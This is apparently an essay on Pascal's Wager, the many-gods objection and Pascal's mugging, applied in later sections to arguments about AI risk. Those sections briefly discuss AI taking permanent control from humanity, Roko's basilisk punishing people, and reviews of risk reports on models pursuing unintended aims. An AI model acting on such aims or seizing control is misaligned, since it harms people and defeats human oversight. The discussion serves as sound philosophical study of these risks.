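| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

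Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. Following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10, so Zeus is the better bet. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus is worth only 0.1ω + 50.

Chen and Rubio describe the second case as one in which the probabilities favor atheism. That is slightly misleading, because the 0.5 probability of a godless world adds the same 50 to every row. Atheism wins because Apollo is twice as probable as Zeus. If Zeus had a probability of 0.1, Athena and Apollo 0.05 each, and a godless world 0.8, following Zeus would still be the better bet. Even someone fairly sure that there is no god would have to choose by comparing the probabilities of Zeus and Apollo.

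Atheism's advantage over following Zeus is 2ω times the difference between Apollo's probability and Zeus's. This is the formula for Flew's mirrored pairs with ω in place of a finite H, and it gives his argument a defined sum where it previously had an undefined one. If Apollo and Zeus are equally probable, the infinite parts cancel and ordinary considerations decide, as Flew said they should. Any positive real difference between their probabilities outweighs all ordinary considerations.

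Chen and Rubio prefer giving salvation the infinite value ω to giving it a very large finite value because some people cannot be bribed. They imagine Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and whom no sum of money would persuade to bet on Ra. No sum is large enough to persuade her if salvation is worth ω, but some sum must be if salvation has a finite value and she values each extra dollar equally.

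Allowing infinite rewards of different sizes creates a problem, because a larger reward can outweigh a higher probability. Chen and Rubio show that if Apollo offers a larger order of infinity than Zeus, Apollo is the better bet even when he is much less probable, unless his probability is infinitesimal. A less probable god can also be the better bet when gods reward good followers more than bad ones. In one of their examples, Athena is the better bet even though her probability is 0.4 and Zeus's is 0.6, because the bettor expects to be a poor follower of Zeus and a good follower of Athena, whose best followers receive ω².

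Hájek objects that Pascal considered salvation the best thing possible, but whatever surreal number is assigned to it, there is a larger one. Chen and Rubio reply that a larger number does not mean that a better reward exists, since the numbers only represent a person's preferences. This seems right, but an objector can describe a god who offers something better. Bartha thinks people who start from an ordinary earthly life should refuse to risk a good Heaven for a better one, in which case only the probabilities matter. He presents this as prudent advice, not as a requirement of reason.

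### Rewards that grow year by year

Jackson and Rogers avoid infinite numbers by considering how much happiness each religion offers per year and for how long. They compare the totals after a year, a century and so on, and look for the value that the ratio between them approaches. In their example, a man named Peter chooses among eight simplified worldviews, whose rewards and punishments are measured in units per year.

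| Worldview | Probability | Reward | Punishment | Duration | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 2 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | forever | 2 |
| Platonism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 2 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 2 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | forever | 4 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | forever | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | forever | 5 |
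| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | forever | 3 |

Atheism has the highest expected value for the first century. Platonism and Buddhism are tied after 10,000 years, and Buddhism leads after 100 trillion. In the long run only the eternal afterlives matter, and Islam leads. Universalism contributes 2 units a year to everyone. A Muslim also has an expected gain of 0.3 from Islam and an expected loss of 0.8 from the other three eternal religions, for a total of 1.5 units a year, compared with 0.6 for an atheist.

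Islam beats Mormonism and Hinduism, which are just as probable, only because its Hell is worse. A religion can therefore win under this method by threatening a worse Hell. Suppose Peter moves 0.001 of his probability from atheism to a new religion with the same Heaven and a Hell of 1,000 units a year. The expected value of following it would be 0.61 units a year, compared with only 0.5 for Islam. Jackson and Rogers see that a Heaven with unlimited pleasure would cause this kind of problem, and they assume that no finite being can feel infinite pleasure in a moment. But the pain in the new religion's Hell is finite at every moment, so they need a fixed limit on pain as well as pleasure, and a reason for setting it at a particular level.

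They also expect that Mougin and Sober's afterlife won't make atheism the best choice for most people. In Peter's case, a small probability would be enough. If he gave that afterlife 0.05 of the 0.5 probability he assigns to atheism, with a reward and punishment of 10, atheists would expect 1.1 units a year and Muslims 1.0.

### What each method does with Hell

If two gods each save their own followers and damn everyone else, and their Heavens and Hells are equal, all three methods favor the more probable god. They disagree about how much risk of Hell is worth taking. This question arises, for example, when one way of life carries a 60 percent chance of Heaven and a 40 percent chance of Hell, and the alternative guarantees an ordinary life followed by nothing.

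If Hell has a value of −ω, as Chen and Rubio assume, the gamble is worth 0.2ω and a person should take it. Jackson and Rogers would agree if a year in Hell were as bad as a year in Heaven is good, but not if it were twice as bad.

Bartha makes damnation the base-point, which leaves open how an ordinary life compares with Heaven. He thinks nobody would risk Hell to exchange one for the other, so both count as 1 and Hell as 0. The gamble, with its 40 percent chance of Hell, is then worth 0.6, less than an ordinary life, and a person should refuse it. He also allows for people to whom an ordinary life counts as 0 beside Heaven, but they would have to accept even a 1 percent chance of Heaven and a 99 percent chance of Hell instead of an ordinary life. Rational choice theory doesn't settle which attitude to Hell is correct, yet that attitude can determine what a person should do in a Wager where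 unbelief is safer than following the wrong god.

### Beliefs that settle down

Bartha later asked what happens to a person's probabilities if they keep taking the Wager. In work from 2012 and in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (2018), he treats religious hypotheses like populations that compete for survival. As Graham Oppy explains in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, at each step a person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the expected relative utility of betting on it and divides by the average for all the bets. They repeat this until the probabilities stop changing.

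Suppose a jealous god, who saves only his followers, and a very nice god, who saves everyone, each start with a probability of 1/2. Betting on the jealous god always wins, so it is worth 1. Betting on the nice god wins only if he exists, so it is worth 1/2. The average is 3/4, and the jealous god's probability rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Repeating the calculation raises it to 6/7, then 42/43, and on toward 1. Bartha also requires the final probabilities to hold when new gods are added, and he concludes that a person should end up assigning all their probability to jealous gods.

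An obvious objection is that nothing in this process is evidence. The nice god becomes improbable only because there is no point in betting on him. Even if we accept the process, it doesn't help against an afterlife that rewards only atheists, which works in the calculation just like a jealous god. If a jealous god starts at 0.6 and this afterlife at 0.4, the god's probability rises to about 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. If the god starts at 0.4 instead, the probability of the atheists' afterlife rises in the same way. The process enlarges whatever advantage a person starts with, so it can't show which hypothesis deserved the advantage.

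### Duncan's modest objection

All these repairs defeat the ambitious objection, but they are inconsistent with Pascal's claim that any positive probability of God is enough. A believer has to show that their god is more probable than the gods who reward the opposite. Duncan bases a "modest" many-gods objection on this requirement.

He treats the value of salvation, H, as finite but as large as one likes. Let p be the probability of the Christian-favoring god, s the probability of the skeptic-favoring god, and f the worldly advantage of not believing. Christian belief then has the higher expected utility exactly when p − s is greater than f/H. Because H is so large, f/H is close to zero, so for practical purposes the condition is that p is greater than s. He adds that the rest of his argument would work equally well with the probability tie-breaker.

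Most people would say that p is obviously greater. Duncan concentrates on scripture as a reason for favoring one god over another, rather than on tradition or simplicity, which were discussed in the last section. He grants that the New Testament supports the Christian-favoring god and that no scripture supports the other, but he considers this evidence extremely weak.

Duncan then argues that neither god is morally plausible, because it is unjust to deny people salvation for an innocent belief. Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher has still acted wrongly. Duncan concludes that each god's probability is well below 1 percent, though not zero, since he might be mistaken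 about the morality.

Duncan considers the skeptic-favoring god somewhat less unjust. The Wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and among them unbelievers respect the evidence while believers go beyond it. A god who saves unbelievers therefore at least rewards an intellectual virtue. This moral advantage counts against the other god's scriptural advantage, and Duncan thinks nobody can weigh the two precisely enough to say whether p or s is greater. The Wager then recommends neither belief nor unbelief.

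A defender might switch to a god who saves all theists, which seems less arbitrary. Duncan replies that this god loses most of the support of scripture, since scriptures usually promise salvation to those who believe in them. A morally imperfect god who favors Christians would avoid the moral objection but would also lack scriptural support, because Christians do not worship an imperfect god.

This argument is better than Flew's in one respect, because Duncan needs only that we can't tell which of the two probabilities is greater, whereas Flew needed them to be equal. The weighing is still its weakest step. Duncan relies partly on both probabilities being tiny, so that any difference between them must be tiny too. But when H is enormous, only the ranking matters, and small probabilities are not always hard to rank. Ten tickets in a national lottery are clearly better than one, even though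 the chance of winning is negligible either way.

The argument therefore depends on scripture and morality being closely matched, and Duncan gives little reason to expect this. If scripture multiplied the probability of the Christian-favoring god by five, and the moral consideration only doubled that of his rival, the wager would clearly favor belief. Scripture can raise the probability that much and still be too weak as evidence to justify belief.

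The moral advantage also looks smaller on inspection. The skeptic-favoring god in Duncan's table saves every unbeliever and annihilates every theist, so he rewards respect for evidence only roughly. A god who cared about that virtue would not save people who are atheists out of habit or spite, or annihilate theists who have studied the arguments carefully and found them convincing.

Duncan could answer that nobody knows whether the right figure for scripture is five or one and a half. That is fair, but not knowing which probability is greater does not by itself produce a stalemate. Expected utility still favors belief for someone who leans even slightly toward p. To avoid this, Duncan needs to say that a reasonable person may have no exact probabilities here, only ranges that overlap. This view is respectable, and his remarks on the limits of human estimation point toward it, but his argument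 would depend on it more than on his comparison of scripture and morality.

In a later survey, *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, Jackson recommends combining the Wager with ordinary evidence. The evidence shows which religion with an infinite afterlife is most probable, and the Wager gives a reason to commit to that religion even if its probability is well below one half. This would answer Duncan if the evidence were clear enough to rank the two gods. But as a general rule, it conflicts with the table Jackson made with Rogers. Universalism was Peter's most probable worldview with an infinite afterlife, yet betting on it tied for last place because a universalist god would have saved him anyway.

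## The same reasoning in Pascal's mugging and AI risk

Pascal's mugging keeps the structure of the Wager but uses only finite numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A man claims to have magic powers from outside our universe and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The stakes are so large that even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth seems to require handing over the money. The arrows are a notation for numbers far too large to write out. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion threes.

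Yudkowsky worried about a common way of assigning probabilities, which makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest full description is. A slightly longer description can specify vastly more victims, so the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He feared that if someone built an AI that calculated this way, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

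*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a short dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a reward for his wallet instead. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can supply any finite number of happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep such a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected reward 100 days. When Pascal wonders whether infinity has confused him, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite," and Pascal hands over the wallet.

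Yudkowsky was right that finite stakes cancel only if they balance exactly. He also thought that rival gods dealt easily with the original Wager, because infinities are all the same size and so cancel, but this was too quick, since infinity minus infinity is undefined. The advantage of following one of a mirrored pair of gods was 2H(p − q). Bostrom's mugger punishes nobody, so the advantage of paying him is H(p − q) minus the price, where p is the probability that paying brings the reward and q is the probability that refusing brings it.

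In Bostrom's example, H is 10¹⁸ days and p is 10⁻¹⁶. Refusing is better only if p − q is less than 10⁻¹⁸, so q must be more than 99 percent of p. If the mugger makes the offer a thousand times larger and p stays the same, q must be within a thousandth of a percent of p.

### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue. Pascal first tries to escape by assigning lower probabilities to larger offers. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who says that for any offer of x days, 2ˣ other people are silently promising Pascal the same. The expected reward again grows without limit. Pascal could choose a probability that falls as fast as 2ˣ rises, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

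A stranger then points out that the others in the alley may have plans of their own. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he turned the mugger down, which is no more outlandish than the mugger's story. Pascal had considered only the remote possibility the mugger pointed out, that paying might be rewarded, and had overlooked equally remote ways he might be rewarded for refusing.

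This is Flew's argument with muggers in place of gods, and it depends on the same equality between opposing possibilities. Hiller and Hasan hold that Pascal, from his perspective, has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. Their stranger admits that if Pascal did have such a reason, perhaps he should pay.

The mugger's promise seems to be such a reason. Flew's hidden God doesn't reveal what he wants, but the mugger has told Pascal what he will do, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that asking for the wallet is evidence that the mugger has no powers, because an ordinary con man is more likely to want a wallet than a being with the powers he claims.

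This is correct, but it doesn't restore the balance, which depends on what the mugger would do if he did have powers. Suppose that, given his request, the probability that he has powers is only 2 in 10¹⁹, and that if he has them he is more likely to reward payment than refusal, by 60 to 40. Then p − q is 4 in 10²⁰, and the offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth 0.04 of a day, so Pascal should keep his wallet. But if the mugger offers 10²⁰ days and Pascal's probabilities don't change, the offer is worth four days and he should pay.

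The best defense of the many-muggers reply is that the 60 to 40 split might be reversed, because a powerful being who makes such offers could be testing people for greed. If Pascal can't tell which way the split goes, he can't conclude that he should pay or that the two possibilities balance exactly.

Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A car trip has a slight chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel.

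### Roko's basilisk

The closest parallel to Flew's gods in discussions of AI is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Roko imagined a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Like Pascal's God, it threatens anyone who takes its possible existence seriously and does nothing.

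The many-gods reply is that another possible AI might punish the people who did help. An AI designed to protect human welfare, for example, might blame people for rushing to build a dangerous technology. The basilisk also has no clear reason to carry out its threat, because once it exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. These points don't show that the two AIs are equally probable, but nobody has received a promise from either, so the basilisk lacks even the weak evidence that the mugger's word provides.

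### The charge against AI-risk arguments

Most people who want to reduce the risk from AI think advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. They are not worried about a vengeful machine. When they argue that a tiny reduction in that risk outweighs everything else because so many future lives are at stake, critics call the argument a Pascal's mugging.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge in Vox in 2015, after attending a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021), Matthews imagined a wizard who says that humans will go extinct unless someone pays him $10 to cast a spell. Matthews argued that if any chance of preventing extinction is worth more than fighting poverty, then paying the wizard is too.

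His target was a calculation by Bostrom, which Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes from his article. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives if people travel between solar systems and learn to emulate brains in computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being correct, he wrote, lowering existential risk by just "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be enormously valuable. Multiplying these figures gives 10³⁰ expected lives.

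In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) extends such reasoning to everyday actions, using the example of a mugger in a pub who wants a pint. The mugger does not need to claim magical powers, because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Hiller and Hasan think their reply covers some of these cases, but only those where doing something else is equally likely to bring comparable remote benefits.

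A more recent critic, the writer Cory Doctorow, shared a stage with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2026. Bengio insisted that it was irresponsible not to take precautions when superhuman AI might do terrible things. Doctorow (2026), in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, compares this to Pascal's reasoning. But he also describes Bengio as very certain that such AI is coming, and someone who thinks a disaster is likely doesn't need Pascal's argument to justify precautions. Doctorow believes that current techniques will not produce intelligence, so the two men mainly disagree about how probable such AI is.

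Matthews has changed his mind about that probability. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that he was plainly wrong to dismiss the people who expected AI to transform society. He does not return to the wizard example, and he doesn't need to, because an argument from 10⁵² future lives can be bad even if AI is dangerous.

The word "Pascalian" covers two complaints about work on AI risk. The first is that the chance of making a difference is too small to act on. The second is that the work could just as easily do harm, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. Only the second resembles Flew's objection, because it raises a possibility opposite to the one in the argument. Matthews's wizard illustrates the first, since nobody suspects that his spell might cause the extinction it is meant to prevent.

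### How small are the probabilities?

Matthews also objected that the probabilities were made up. He thought nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation would reduce the risk by about 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁶, yet the calculated benefit is huge with the first number and almost zero with the second. Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, replied that nobody should use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher who is caught by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all in the same second, on the day of a tied presidential election between Trump and Sanders, with a second consecutive winning lottery ticket in his pocket. He estimated the probability of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵.

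Alexander's example rules out 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁷ is right. His more important point is that people concerned about AI seldom use the astronomical argument and don't depend on it. Many of them think the danger is large and near. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 and 50 percent, and sometimes 99.

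These are informal answers from people with an unusual view of the danger. The author notes that people who think AI will soon cause extinction are the ones who take jobs trying to prevent it. The author's guess is about 1 percent, which is still an ordinary probability, about the chance that a person in the United States is in prison or jail.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has reviewed parts of an August 2026 risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that developers did not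 intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it is a limited outside check. A low risk from the July 2026 models does not predict the risk from more capable ones, and a low risk can still be far above 10⁻¹⁷.

A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* objected that the tiny probability in these arguments is the probability that the future will contain septillions of people, not the probability of extinction, and that a high risk of extinction soon makes such a future less likely. This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it doesn't affect anyone whose concern is the eight billion people alive now.

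The total risk can also be high even if no one person can do much about it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to Heaven or Hell. A stranger offers to make it land on Heaven in exchange for your wallet. This is still a mugging because, although the chance of Hell is 50 percent, the chance that paying will prevent it is tiny.

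Thornley thinks that individuals have a much better chance of affecting AI, partly because almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, since few people that close to a president ever change a policy. A more helpful question is how small a probability must be before people should ignore it. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, and a career or a large grant could plausibly change the danger from AI by that much.

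### When the work might do harm

Suppose a research grant lowers the chance of AI killing eight billion people by 10 in 10 million. It also speeds up AI development, which raises the chance by 4 in 10 million. The net reduction is 6 in 10 million, so the grant saves 4,800 lives in expectation. If the added risk is also 10 in 10 million, the two effects cancel and the money is wasted. If it is 12 in 10 million, the grant causes 1,600 deaths in expectation.

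In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when people may assume that effects they cannot foresee will cancel out. In one example, someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and could lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But not helping her could have the same result through an equally plausible chain of events. Greaves concludes that the two possibilities should have equal probabilities, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping.

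The expected effects cancel, as they do for two equally probable gods with opposite rewards and punishments, but the actual effects probably will not. If an action has many independent effects, some good and some bad, their total tends to be further from zero the more effects there are.

Critics point out that treating possibilities as equally likely whenever the evidence favors none of them can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book has a cover of a single color might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, or a much lower probability, because red is one of many colors. Greaves replies that this shows the rule has limits, but that it still applies to the old lady's case.

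In what Greaves calls complex cases, there are real reasons to expect better results from one action, different reasons to expect better results from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving people bednets prevents children from dying of malaria but also affects population size, and the serious arguments that a larger population is good are not symmetrical with the serious arguments that it is bad. Greaves denies that inconclusive arguments require people to give a claim and its opposite equal probabilities.

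AI safety work is usually a complex case. Matthews gives the example of Chris Olah, who more or less founded the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Olah's research may help people detect dangerous models, but founding another leading AI company may intensify competition to build them. These effects have different causes, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were exactly the same size. A commenter on the forum version of *The AI people have been right a lot* added that being right about AI's progress is different from having reduced its risks.

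Greaves considers whether a person in such cases should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the added risk from the grant could be anywhere from 2 to 14 in 10 million. The expected result then ranges from 6,400 lives saved to 3,200 lost. A permissive rule forbids an option only if another is better across the whole range, so the person may make the grant or refuse it. A strict rule forbids an option if another is better anywhere in the range, which rules out both. Greaves also takes seriously the view that a person should settle on one figure. If they settle on 8 in 10 million, the expected result is 1,600 lives saved.

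Duncan's claim that nobody can rank his two gods also depends on overlapping ranges, but evidence about AI can narrow a range. Researchers can test whether a safety method works and find out whether companies used it to release models sooner. If they learned that the added risk was at most 6 in 10 million, the grant would save at least 3,200 lives in expectation, and both rules would favor it.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. How much worse it is depends on the stakes. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mentions the possibility that human extinction would be good because ecstatically happy, intelligent crabs would evolve afterward. If eight billion lives are at stake, an error of one in a trillion in weighing such a possibility changes the result by less than a hundredth of a life. Bostrom's figure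 is 10⁵² possible lives, or 10⁵⁰ after multiplying by a 1 percent chance that he is right, and the same error then changes the result by 10³⁸ lives. Someone who relies on his figures can't dismiss such a possibility without showing that the possibilities on each side balance almost exactly.
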